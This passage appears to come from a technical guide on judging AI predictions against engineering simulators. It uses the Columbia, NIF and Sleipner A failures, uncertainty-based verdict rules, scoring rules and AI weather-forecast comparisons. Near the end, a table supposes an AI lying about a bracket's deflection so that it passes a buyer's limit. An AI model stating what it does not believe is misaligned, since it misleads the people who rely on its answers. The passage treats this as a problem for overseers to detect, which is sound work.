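| Property | Tested range | Foam in the *Columbia* analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
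| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |

Volume is not an input to Crater's formula. An engineer who compared only the formula's four inputs with their tested ranges would have found three within range and the diameter too large by a factor of three. That sounds much less alarming than the factor of 400 in volume. For debris of a given shape, density and speed, Crater's predicted depth is proportional to size. It predicts a hole about six times as deep for the foam as for a 3 by 1 by 1 inch test block, but no test had shown that real holes keep growing in proportion to the debris.

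Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in the small tests and its formula doesn't account for the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest. They assumed the foam had not broken through. The engineer who ran the program had formal training but had used it only twice before. He had reservations about applying it to this foam but didn't consult the more experienced team that had handled earlier missions.

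The front edge of the wing is made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite, instead of tiles, and the analysts used a different formula for it. Engineers had calibrated that formula in 1984 by firing cylinders of ice, 0.875 inches wide and 3.75 inches long, at such panels. They did this to help designers choose the panels' thickness, not to assess damage during a flight.

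According to this formula, anything that struck at more than 15 degrees would penetrate the panel. A separate study of the foam's path produced 15 possible impacts, only one of which was on the leading edge, at 21 degrees. Together, the two results implied that this impact would make a hole in the wing. But foam is less dense than ice, so the engineers judged that it could strike at up to 21 degrees without going through. They had no foam tests on these panels to support that figure, and some were uncomfortable with it. Nobody analyzed the leading edge further, and the mission's managers never received a full account of the assumptions.

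The foam had in fact hit the leading edge. On 1 February, hot air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure from the inside. The shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died. Because the fatal damage was not in the tiles, the accident provides little evidence about whether Crater's alarming prediction was correct.

If an AI had warned during the flight that the foam had made a hole in the leading edge, an engineer using the adjusted limit of 21 degrees would have marked this true warning as false. The original limit of 15 degrees would have supported the warning, but only by luck, because small cylinders of ice are poor evidence about a large block of foam. The claim is outside the validation domain, so under the procedure in the previous section neither result should count. The sensible next step was to look at the wing. NASA staff made three separate requests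 for pictures of it in orbit, but managers decided not to obtain them.

### The National Ignition Campaign

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which burn away the outside of a tiny capsule and drive the rest of its shell inwards. This compresses the fuel inside, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen. If the fuel gets hot and dense enough, helium nuclei from the first fusion reactions heat the remaining fuel and the reaction sustains itself. This heating is called alpha heating, and the point at which the reaction sustains itself is called ignition. The National Ignition Campaign aimed to reach ignition by the end of September 2012.

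Physicists had developed their simulators over several decades, but with much weaker lasers. A timeline in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) lists Livermore's earlier laser, Nova, at 120 kilojoules. NIF delivered 1.85 megajoules in 2012, about 15 times as much. No laboratory had ever ignited fusion fuel, so physicists could not compare the simulators with an ignition experiment. The campaign's planners knew about the gap. *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012* acknowledges that they set the specifications without fully understanding ignition physics or knowing all the material properties.

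*External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) reports that the best simulators predicted ignition, or at least substantial alpha heating, for the campaign's capsule designs. The campaign tracked its progress with a threshold factor calculated from the fusion yield and the compression of the fuel. A factor of 1.0 corresponds to a target that releases 1 megajoule as neutrons, and a factor of 0.3 to 0.5 corresponds to one with significant alpha heating. The factor had reached 0.1 by the time of the review in May 2012. The campaign ended that September without ignition.

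The laser and the instruments had worked extremely well, so the reviewers attributed the failure to targets that did not behave as the simulators had predicted. One problem was the X-ray drive, the radiation that pushes the shell inwards. When physicists simulated the capsule with the X-rays they had inferred from their measurements, it did not move like the real one. They therefore applied a correction of up to 60%, which varied during the laser pulse. They chose the correction to make the simulated shock waves and shell motion match the experiments, rather than deriving it from theory. Just before the review, a better description of how the shell's material responds to pressure and heat reduced the correction to about 20%, because much of the apparent error in the X-rays had come from how the simulators modelled the shell.

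The other main problem was mixing. When the shell moved faster than about 300 kilometres per second, some of its material got into the fuel and the yield fell sharply, but the ignition plan called for 370. Designers had expected to burn the shell down to 0.28 milligrams before mixing mattered, but it became serious at 0.40. Crandall reports that the reviewers thought the simulators were of limited use for choosing the next experiments.

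*Progress in modeling ignition implosion experiments on the National Ignition Facility* (Clark, Eder and colleagues, 2013) reports that simulations with the corrected drive match the shell's speed and the time of peak fusion reasonably well but still overpredict the yield, producing on average ten times too many neutrons. The researchers then added missing effects one at a time to a simulation of one of the campaign's best shots. In the table below, the compression figure is a ratio based on how many neutrons scatter on their way out, so a higher figure means more tightly compressed fuel.

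| Simulation | Neutrons (hundreds of trillions) | Compression (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly round capsule, corrected drive | 313 | 6.08 |
| Uneven X-rays added | 88.6 | 6.27 |
| Membrane that holds the capsule added | 55.0 | 6.33 |
| Filling tube added | 28.0 | 6.31 |
| Rough surfaces added | 29.4 | 6.31 |
| Shell material mixed into the fuel | 9.2 | 7.70 |
| Uneven layer of frozen fuel added | 9.5 | 7.74 |
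| Similar effects in three dimensions | 7.7 | 8.03 |
| Measured | 4.2 | 6.26 |

The simplest simulation produces 75 times too many neutrons, yet its compression is within 3% of the measured value. The most complete one has a neutron count within a factor of two of the measured value, but its compression is 28% too high. Someone judging by compression alone would have chosen the second simulation in the table, which produces 21 times too many neutrons.

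This explanation was made after the event and covers only one of about two dozen ignition shots. Several of the added effects also depend on the researchers' choices. For example, they simulated 200 nanograms of shell material mixing in, although X-ray measurements indicated about 409, give or take 143. They also could not explain why the supporting membrane, at most about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, disturbed the capsule so much. Earlier simulations had suggested that its effect would be practically invisible.

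In 2011, the simulators predicted that these capsules would ignite. An engineer who trusted them to check an AI's predictions would have rejected a correct prediction that the capsules would not ignite and accepted an incorrect one that they would.

### The forecast of December 2022

Ten years later, physicists at Livermore used the same general kind of simulation to make a much better forecast. In August 2021 a NIF shot had released 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy from 1.9 megajoules of laser light. Attempts to repeat it showed that the design was extremely sensitive to small differences in the capsule and the laser. Kustowski and colleagues used these disappointing repeats to measure how much could go wrong:

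1. They ran about 30,000 simulations of the capsule, varying eight inputs such as the evenness of the X-rays, the timing and the amount of mixing.
2. They trained a neural network to imitate the simulator, because the next step needs about a million evaluations.
3. They worked out which combinations of faults would reproduce the measurements from the August 2021 shot and its repeats. This gave them a probability distribution of faults.
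4. They ran a few dozen simulations of a new design, adapted the network to it, and applied the same distribution of faults.

By this time, ignition was officially defined as getting more fusion energy out than laser energy in. The new design had a 48% chance of achieving it, compared with 7% for the earlier one. On 5 December 2022 the new design produced 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light.

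This was still a modest extrapolation. The laser energy rose by only 8% and the shell became slightly thicker, whereas the original campaign had relied on simulators developed with lasers many times weaker. The forecast also included an uncertainty based on real shots. Its main assumption was that the new design would have the same kinds of faults as the old one. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the new design supported the predictions, though they were assessing their own method.

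Other accounts give different probabilities. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) puts the chance of ignition at more than 70%, and its abstract describes this as a prediction made before the experiment. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives the exact figure as 74%. But according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*, the forecast that the laboratory's leaders saw a few days before the shot was just over 50%. An abstract for a talk at Imperial College London puts the forecast a week before the shot at about 50%. The laboratory's director told reporters the same month that the chance had been "better than 50%", according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models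 predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*.

The most likely explanation comes from a Gizmodo interview with Kelli Humbird, one of the physicists on the team, which reports that later changes to the physics raised the figure from 50% to 70%. If so, the forecast made before the shot was about 50%, and 74% is what an improved version of the method gives for the same shot. Accounts also differ on the older design's chance, from 7% in the 2023 slides to 17.3% in a graph from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and neither source explains the difference.

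One successful shot can hardly decide between these versions. Ignition was about seven times as likely under a forecast of 48% as under one of 7%, so it is decent evidence that the new design was better. But it was only 1.5 times as likely under 74% as under 48%. Checking whether events forecast at 50% happen half the time takes many forecasts, as in weather forecasting. Humbird cautioned that a single good prediction was not enough to validate the method.

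A forecast near 50% is also of little use for judging a yes-or-no answer, because it contradicts neither a prediction of ignition nor a prediction of failure. Such a forecast is less satisfying than the confident predictions of 2012, but it would have stopped an engineer from accusing an AI of an error for giving either answer.

### The Sleipner A platform

Norwegian engineers designed Sleipner A, a gas platform for the North Sea, with a concrete base of 24 large hollow cells. Small triangular gaps between the cells, called tricells, filled with water when the base was low in the sea, so their walls had to withstand the water's pressure. According to *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform* (Barry, 2013), the base was the twelfth of its type and would stand in much shallower water than its predecessors. The designers used software developed for those earlier platforms, so they seemed to be applying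 it to a familiar kind of design.

The designers of an offshore platform needed to know whether its tricell walls would hold when the builders lowered the base deep into a fjord to attach the deck. The walls had to be safe under 70 metres of water, so with the usual safety factor of 1.5 they should not have failed until 105 metres. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) reports that the formula from the Norwegian concrete code predicts failure at 120 metres. The finite element analysis of the whole base also gave no warning, because it seriously underestimated the shear, the sideways force that tends to slice through a wall near its ends.

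On 23 August 1991, a wall failed at about 65 metres. Water poured in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and imploded. All 14 people on board escaped, but the total loss was about 700 million dollars. According to a summary of the investigation by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, the calculation underestimated the shear by 47%, so the real force was nearly twice the calculated one. The investigators also blamed poorly anchored steel reinforcement.

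Two kinds of error combined here. Barry traces the shear error to badly shaped cells in the finite element grid and to the way analysts extrapolated the results to the edge of the wall. A careful grid study might well have exposed those errors, but not the error in the code's formula, which was wrong about the concrete itself. Collins and colleagues later analysed the wall with a program based on extensive tests of reinforced concrete, and their first run predicted failure at 62 metres. They already knew the answer, so the result is weaker evidence than a blind prediction would have been. But full-scale tests of a section of wall supported the investigators' conclusions about how it had failed and under what load.

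An AI that predicted failure at 65 metres would have looked badly wrong in 1991. The concrete code would have given a failure depth nearly twice as great, and the software would not have identified the ends of the walls as a weak point. The company's expensive quality assurance also missed the errors. The designers of the replacement did the calculations by hand, as their predecessors had done 20 years earlier, rather than wait for corrected software. The new base received its deck in April 1993.

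### Why the extrapolations failed

The main problem at NIF was a new physical regime. The capsule designers had estimated where mixing would begin, but it began much earlier. An engineer who checks for a change of regime therefore needs experimental evidence of where the boundary lies, as well as evidence that the simulator is accurate. Without it, a claim that seems well inside a regime may be outside it.

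Tuning a simulator can hide errors that cancel each other under the tested conditions but not elsewhere. For example, the steel bracket's 5 mm thick arm dropped by 10.40 mm under 234 newtons, while the simulator gave 9.95 mm. Suppose a slight tilt at the wall caused the gap, but the engineer reduced the simulated steel's stiffness until the simulator also gave 10.40 mm. If the workshop then made the arm 10 mm thick and kept the same load and joint, the tuned simulator would give 1.30 mm, because doubling the thickness divides the bending by eight. The real arm would bend by about 1.24 mm and still drop 0.45 mm from the tilt, for a total of 1.69 mm, so the tuned simulator's result would be 23% too low.

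NIF's drive correction also adjusted the wrong part of the simulation. It corrected the simulated shell's motion but could not correct the yield. Measuring several quantities at once makes this kind of fault easier to find, because a single adjustment seldom corrects every quantity.

A record of conservative predictions may not hold outside the tested range either. As an invented example, suppose a formula makes hole depth proportional to debris size and overestimates the depth of holes from one-inch debris by 50%. If real depth grows as size to the power of 1.3, six-inch debris will make a hole 6^0.3, or about 1.7, times as deep as proportional growth would give, and the formula will underestimate its depth by about 12%. Nobody knows whether Crater's error would have changed sign in this way, but tests on small debris could not rule it out.

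Engineers need to explain a conservative error before they rely on it outside the tested range, as with Oliver and colleagues' warm damper. The *Columbia* engineers had part of an explanation, because the tiles have a dense lower layer that would resist penetration. But they had no test of how well that layer resists a block of foam that size.

Past success can be even weaker evidence than a conservative record. A platform that stays up shows that its walls are stronger than the load on them, but not by how much. Its designers may have miscalculated the forces and been saved by a generous safety margin. The eleven earlier bases were therefore much less informative than a test that loaded a single wall until it broke.

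The *Columbia* engineers also adjusted the results for the tiles and the leading edge after seeing them, and both adjustments turned an alarming output into a reassuring one. An engineer checking an AI should therefore write down any allowance for a simulator's known bias, and the experiments that support it, before the run.

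## Reaching a verdict when the AI and the simulator disagree

An AI's prediction and a simulator's result will almost never match exactly, so an engineer needs a rule for how large a gap counts against the AI. If the only verdicts are "right" and "wrong", the engineer has to pass or fail the AI even when the simulator is too imprecise to tell. Under a fairer rule, the simulator's result can contradict the prediction, be consistent with it, or leave the question undecided.

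### A rule with three outcomes

Suppose the workshop makes a new bracket from the same high-strength steel, with an arm 4.7 mm thick instead of 5 mm. The length, the joint and the 234-newton load stay the same, and tests on similar arms put the bracket inside the validation domain. The simulator gives a drop of 12.0 mm. It underestimated the drop of the 5 mm arm by 0.45 mm, and later tests showed that a slight tilt at the wall caused the error. The tilt should add the same 0.45 mm to the new arm's drop, so the engineer corrects the result to 12.45 mm.

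This figure has two main sources of uncertainty. The correction comes from a validation experiment with a standard uncertainty of about 0.36 mm. The new arm's thickness is uncertain by 1%, which could change the drop by about 0.37 mm. Together they give a standard uncertainty of about 0.5 mm.

The engineer divides the difference between the AI's claim and 12.45 mm by this uncertainty. The claim is consistent with the simulator if the result is two or less, and inconsistent if it is more than three. Anything in between is undecided.

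| AI's claim | Distance from 12.45 mm | Distance in uncertainties | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9 mm | 0.45 mm | 0.9 | Consistent |
| 13.8 mm | 1.35 mm | 2.7 | Undecided |
| 15.0 mm | 2.55 mm | 5.1 | Contradicted |

These numbers and thresholds are only illustrative. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an exactly correct claim would differ from the simulator's result by more than two uncertainties about once in 22 checks, and by more than three about once in 370. Real errors are often larger than a normal distribution implies, so wrong verdicts would probably be more common. An engineer could set the upper threshold higher if a false accusation would do serious harm.

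Without the bias correction, the claim of 13.8 mm would be 3.6 uncertainties from the simulator's result, and the engineer would have marked it as contradicted. The wording of a claim can also affect the verdict. If the AI says "about 15 mm" and means anything from 14.5 to 15.5 mm, the engineer should measure from the nearer end of that range. Here that end is still 4.1 uncertainties away, so the verdict is the same.

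A consistent claim may still be false, because any answer from 11.45 to 13.45 mm passes and at most one of them is exactly right. Under this rule, a claim has to be wrong by about 2.3 mm before the simulator has a 95% chance of contradicting it. The check can therefore catch large errors in this bracket's predicted drop but will miss most small ones.

Industrial inspectors use similar rules. iTeh Standards' *Statistical methods* summarises an international standard for judging whether a product meets its specification. The standard allows inconclusive results and includes a two-stage procedure whose second test reduces the risk of a wrong decision. For an AI's claim, the second stage could be a better measurement of the arm's thickness.

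### A safety limit inside the uncertainty

Suppose the bracket is safe only if its arm drops by less than 13 mm, and the AI says it is safe. The limit is 1.1 standard uncertainties above the corrected result, so if the errors are normally distributed, the arm has about a 14% chance of dropping by 13 mm or more.

The AI is probably right, but the simulator can't distinguish a true "safe" from a false one. The real drop could be 12.6 mm, which is safe, or 13.2 mm, which is not. The simulator would give 12.0 mm in both cases, because the difference comes from details the engineer hasn't measured. The opposite answer, "unsafe", would also pass the check. For a yes-or-no claim, the engineer should test the opposite claim as well and record "undecided" if both pass.

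Laboratories have the same problem when they certify products, and JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) is the international guide to it. TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, warns that a laboratory that ignores measurement uncertainty can be wrong up to half the time when a result lies right at the limit. A common remedy is a guard band, a margin between the real limit and the highest result the laboratory will accept. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from Britain's accreditation body UKAS, covers how to calculate a guard band and why simply comparing a result with a limit is not a valid decision rule.

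With a guard band of two uncertainties, the engineer would use the bracket only if the corrected result were 12.0 mm or less. At 12.45 mm, this bracket fails. But the guard band protects the people under the bracket, so failing it is no reason to mark the AI's answer as false. To separate 12.45 mm from the 13 mm limit by three uncertainties, the engineer would have to reduce the uncertainty from 0.5 mm to about 0.18 mm, and loading the real bracket would probably be easier.

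### Predictions that come with probabilities

An AI may instead answer with a probability, such as an 80% chance that a bracket will stay under its limit. As with the forecasts of ignition, one outcome is weak evidence of how good the probability was. If 80% is exactly right and a rival AI answers 70%, the rival's forecast will still score better on the roughly one bracket in five that exceeds its limit.

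Comparing the AIs over many predictions requires a suitable way to score them. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. If an AI believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, it should expect a score of

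$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected score is lowest when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. For example, an AI that believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. If the score used the absolute difference between *p* and *o* instead of the squared difference, the AI's best report would be 100%, so the score would reward exaggeration.

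A proper score therefore gives an AI no reason to report a probability that it doesn't hold. But a poor score is not evidence of dishonesty, because a sincere AI with bad information will also score poorly. It can also take many predictions to tell two forecasters apart. In the example of 80% against 70%, the expected difference in Brier score is 0.01, but the difference on a single bracket has a standard deviation of about 0.08. The engineer would need roughly 250 independent brackets for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

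For a quantity such as a drop in millimetres, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, define as

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{z \ge y\}\right)^2 dz.$$

*F*(*z*) is the predicted probability that the result will be no larger than *z*, *y* is the measured result, and the last term is 1 when *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula adds up Brier scores for every possible limit *z*. If the bracket drops by 13.2 mm, an AI that predicted exactly 12.45 mm scores 0.75 mm, equal to its error. An AI that predicted 12.45 mm with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 mm scores about 0.50 mm, because it allowed for a larger drop.

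Even a proper score can mislead if the engineer applies it only to dramatic outcomes. If the workshop scored only the predictions for brackets that broke, an AI that predicted failure for every bracket would look perfect, because nobody would count its false alarms. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. The workshop can avoid it by deciding, before it knows the outcomes, which predictions to score.

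### Why most flags can be wrong

The share of false claims among those checked also affects how likely a verdict is to be correct. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims and 20 are false. A check flags 95% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| True claims | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 flags are right, or 28%. If the engineer treated every flag as proof that a claim is false, most of the verdicts would be wrong. The check is still useful, since a flag raises the chance that a claim is false from 2% to 28%, and it misses only one false claim. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same check would produce 230 flags, and 190 of them would be right.

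A second check can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If it were as accurate as the first, it would again flag about 18 of the 19 false claims among the 68 flagged, but only two or three of the 49 true ones. Rerunning the same simulator with the same inputs would flag all 49 true claims again.

Weather forecasters see this effect with rare events. HRES is the high-resolution simulator of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and many meteorologists regard it as the best of its kind. Biegert and colleagues checked how well its forecasts for 2022, made 1 to 10 days ahead, predicted heat records, meaning temperatures that broke the local record for the month. HRES predicted 53% of the records that occurred, but 65% of the records it predicted did not occur. If an AI predicted no record and HRES predicted one, marking the AI wrong would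 usually be a mistake.

### When the AI is more accurate than the simulator

The verdicts so far measure how far a claim is from the simulator's result, and they count against the AI only if the simulator is the better guide. Suppose instead that the AI's past predictions for similar brackets had a standard uncertainty of only 0.2 mm, compared with the simulator's 0.5 mm. If their errors are independent, the simulator's expected share of any gap between them is

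$$\frac{u_S^2}{u_S^2 + u_A^2} = \frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.86,$$

where $u_S$ and $u_A$ are the uncertainties of the simulator and the AI. When the AI says 13.8 mm, the best estimate of the real drop is then about 13.6 mm, much closer to the AI. The claim of 15.0 mm is different, because neither uncertainty can easily explain a gap of 2.55 mm. Somebody may have entered a wrong dimension, or the AI may have misread the question.

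Weather forecasting is the best-documented field in which AIs now compete with trusted simulators. These AIs are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather and produce maps of numbers instead of sentences, so comparing them with simulators tests their accuracy, not their honesty.

In August 2025, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that the simulator still forecast record-breaking weather better than the AIs did. They defined a record for each place and calendar month using data from 1979 to 2017, roughly the data the AIs had learned from. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020, though a single heatwave can produce many of these. The journal version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026),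 gives the full design.

Most of the AIs were more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AIs underestimated the heat in heat records and the cold in cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AIs have a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

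In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of limit directly. They trained the weather AI FourCastNet 25 times, five times on each of five training sets. One set was complete. Another left out every moment when air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, removing roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5. A third was as short as the second but kept the strong storms, so that the researchers could rule out an effect of having less data. They then tested the AIs on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

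The versions trained without any strong storms failed badly at forecasting them. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the versions trained on the complete set or the shortened control set reached Category 5 pressures, below 970 hectopascals, while every forecast from the versions trained without strong storms stayed above 980. These versions forecast ordinary weather about as well as the others, and nothing in their output indicated that strong storms were beyond their ability. Each of the two remaining training sets lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin. The AIs trained on them did much better in that basin than those trained without any strong storms, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

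An AI, too, has something like a validation domain. If engineers want to overrule a simulator because the AI has a better record, that record needs to include cases similar to the one in dispute. For example, thousands of good forecasts of mild weather are weak evidence that an AI can predict a hurricane.

#### The newest comparisons

A more recent paper, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), reached a different result for heat. It compared two Google AIs, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 simulator runs with slightly different starting conditions. Both AIs also produce many possible forecasts instead of one. For land temperatures in 2022, forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25% better than the simulator's, and GenCast's was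 17% better. For predicting whether record heat would occur, their Brier scores were 24% and 21% better.

Depending on the forecast length, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every run in the simulator's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the simulator's figure to 9–16%, though its Brier scores for records remained worse than the AIs'. As with the bracket, much of the simulator's apparent weakness was a known bias that someone could correct before using the simulator to check an AI's predictions.

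Wessel and colleagues argue that the earlier comparison was unfair. AIs that give a single forecast are usually trained to minimise squared error, so their forecasts tend towards the average of all likely outcomes, which is seldom extreme. HRES gives one possible course of the weather, which may well be extreme. Scoring forecasts only on the records that occurred favours HRES, because its false alarms don't count.

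Biegert and colleagues, who include the lead author of the earlier study, tested this by scoring the same single forecasts in several ways. When they scored only records that occurred, HRES generally did best. When they also counted false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than the AIs at longer forecast lengths, although that score penalises a false alarm up to three times as heavily as a comparable miss. When they first corrected each system's tendency to predict too many or too few extremes, the differences were much smaller. The systems' forecasts contained roughly the same information but had different errors. For example, the AI Aurora missed 73% of heat records, compared with 47% for HRES, but only 29% of the records Aurora predicted did not happen.

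This is a strong objection to reading the 2025 result as proof that AIs have less information about extremes. It doesn't settle the question, because Zhang and colleagues also compared misses with false alarms across a range of thresholds and still found that HRES did better. For record heat, the better evidence now supports the newer AIs that forecast probabilities. The evidence for other quantities is more mixed.

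- **Cyclone position.** Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the Google AI FGN assigned more probability to the observed positions than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025.
- **Cyclone wind speed.** In the same comparison, FGN underestimated peak winds and the simulator came closer. A version with extra training on nearly 5,000 observed cyclones seems to have overcome much of this weakness. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, report that its three-day wind forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised US hurricane simulator. Its average position error after five days was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble.
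- **Ordinary wind.** Kocsis and Baran compared ECMWF's own AI with its simulator at 9,246 weather stations in late 2025. The AI's CRPS was about 4% worse. After statistical correction, the simulator kept a clear lead mainly in the first few days.

*WP-MIP* (2026), a comparison project by the World Meteorological Organization, reports that AI forecasts are highly accurate up to 10 days ahead but unphysically smooth. An AI can therefore predict a storm's position better than the simulator does, but its strongest gust less accurately. The engineer needs error records for both the AI and the simulator on the quantity in dispute. Without them, the engineer may reject correct AI predictions because a less accurate simulator disagrees, and training an AI on those verdicts would push it towards the simulator's mistakes.

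### Choosing a measurement that settles the dispute

When the AI and the simulator still disagree, someone should measure the real system. The most useful measurement is the one on which their predictions differ most relative to its error:

$$R = \frac{|a - s|}{u_D},$$

where *a* and *s* are the predictions of the AI and the simulator, and $u_D$ is the standard uncertainty of the measurement.

The AI might explain the undecided claim of 13.8 mm by saying that the arm bends by 12.0 mm, as the simulator predicts, but that the joint tilts four times as much as the engineer thinks. This explanation would imply different values for several things the engineer could measure.

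| Measurement | AI | Corrected simulator | Measurement uncertainty | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop halfway along the arm | 4.65 mm | 3.98 mm | 0.2 mm | 3.4 |
| Drop of the free end | 13.8 mm | 12.45 mm | 0.2 mm | 6.8 |
| Tilt at the wall | 0.0090 radian | 0.0023 radian | 0.0005 radian | 13.5 |

Measuring the tilt separates the two predictions best. It would also show why they differ, which helps with the next bracket. But measuring the tilt tests the AI's explanation, and the AI could be wrong about the joint and still right about the total drop. If only the drop matters, the engineer should measure it directly, since a ratio of 6.8 is already enough to distinguish the predictions.

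The ratio leaves out the uncertainty of the predictions. A measured drop of 13.1 mm would be about halfway between the two predictions, so it would provide very little evidence for either one, even with a good gauge. The engineer should therefore write down beforehand which results would count against the AI, which against the simulator, and which would be inconclusive.

The measurement also has to be independent of both the AI and the simulator. Weather researchers often score forecasts against gridded datasets of past weather, which combine observations with a simulator's output. Wessel and colleagues found that two of these datasets often disagree about extremes. For 2022, one contains 795,818 cases of record heat and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. The operational AIs clearly beat the simulator when scored against the first dataset, on which they had been fine-tuned,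 but the results against the second were mixed.

To settle this, the researchers used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, which the AIs had not trained on directly. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 10% better than the simulator's at three days and 19% better at three and a half. This favors the AI, but by a smaller margin than the first gridded record suggested. The station readings are not fully independent either, because both gridded records already use them.

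### When several simulators agree

If no measurement is possible, an engineer may run more simulators and see whether they agree with the first. How much this adds depends on whether they share errors. For *n* simulators with the same standard uncertainty *u*, the uncertainty of their average is

$$u_{\text{avg}} = u\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them.

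Suppose five simulators each have an uncertainty of 0.5 mm, and their average, after bias correction, is 12.45 mm. If their errors are independent, the average has an uncertainty of 0.22 mm. The AI's claim of 13.8 mm is six uncertainties away, so the simulators contradict it. But if all five model the joint in much the same way, their errors might have a correlation of 0.8. The uncertainty of the average is then 0.46 mm, barely better than with one simulator, and the claim is 2.9 uncertainties away and still undecided. Even a thousand such simulators would only reduce the uncertainty to about 0.45 mm.

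Such correlations are common in weather forecasting. Alet and colleagues found that different physics-based simulators made highly correlated errors in cyclone forecasts. The AI's errors were about as correlated with the simulators' errors as those were with one another, and often less so. Zhang and colleagues found that the AIs in their study also tended to go wrong on the same record-breaking events, possibly because they had learned from the same data. Agreement among three weather AIs may therefore provide little more evidence than a single AI's forecast.

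Many weather AIs also start from the same ECMWF estimate of the current atmosphere as the simulator, so an error in that estimate can make both forecasts wrong. *From observations to forecasts* (ECMWF, 2026) describes an AI that forecasts directly from observations, without this estimate. Its agreement with a conventional forecast would be better evidence that both are right, although a faulty satellite reading would still affect both.

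Engineers can estimate these correlations by comparing the simulators' errors on measured past cases. Without such cases, they should at least list the equations, material data and inputs that the simulators share. A simulator with different assumptions is more useful than several similar ones. In the bracket example, two simulators with a correlation of 0.2 give an uncertainty of 0.39 mm, lower than five with a correlation of 0.8 would give. Hurricane forecasters can benefit in the same way. When Alet and colleagues added their AI to a standard average of several track forecasts, the position error fell by 28% on average.

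## Telling a lie from an honest error

Suppose an AI says that the new bracket, with its 4.7 mm arm, will drop by 10 mm. A buyer will accept the bracket only if it drops by less than 10.5 mm. The corrected simulator gives 12.45 mm, nearly five uncertainties from the AI's answer. The engineer then loads the bracket and measures 12.5 mm. The AI's answer was false, but whether it was dishonest depends on what the AI thought when it answered.

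| AI thinks most likely | AI says | True? | Honest? | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 mm | 12.5 mm | Yes | Yes | Honest and true |
| 10 mm | 10 mm | No | Yes | Honest error |
| 12.5 mm | 10 mm | No | No | Lie |
| 10 mm | 12.5 mm | Yes | No | Dishonest but true by accident |

A simulator helps only with the "True?" column. The engineer hears "10 mm" in both the honest error and the lie, and no improvement to the simulator will distinguish them.

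Researchers disagree about what to call a dishonest answer that is true by accident. *The MASK Benchmark* defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief in order to have someone accept it, so this answer counts as a lie. Cooney and colleagues' definition also requires the statement to be false. An AI may have no belief, however. If its answers to the same question range from 6 to 15 mm, it is probably guessing, and none of the four descriptions fits.

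### When a false answer must be dishonest

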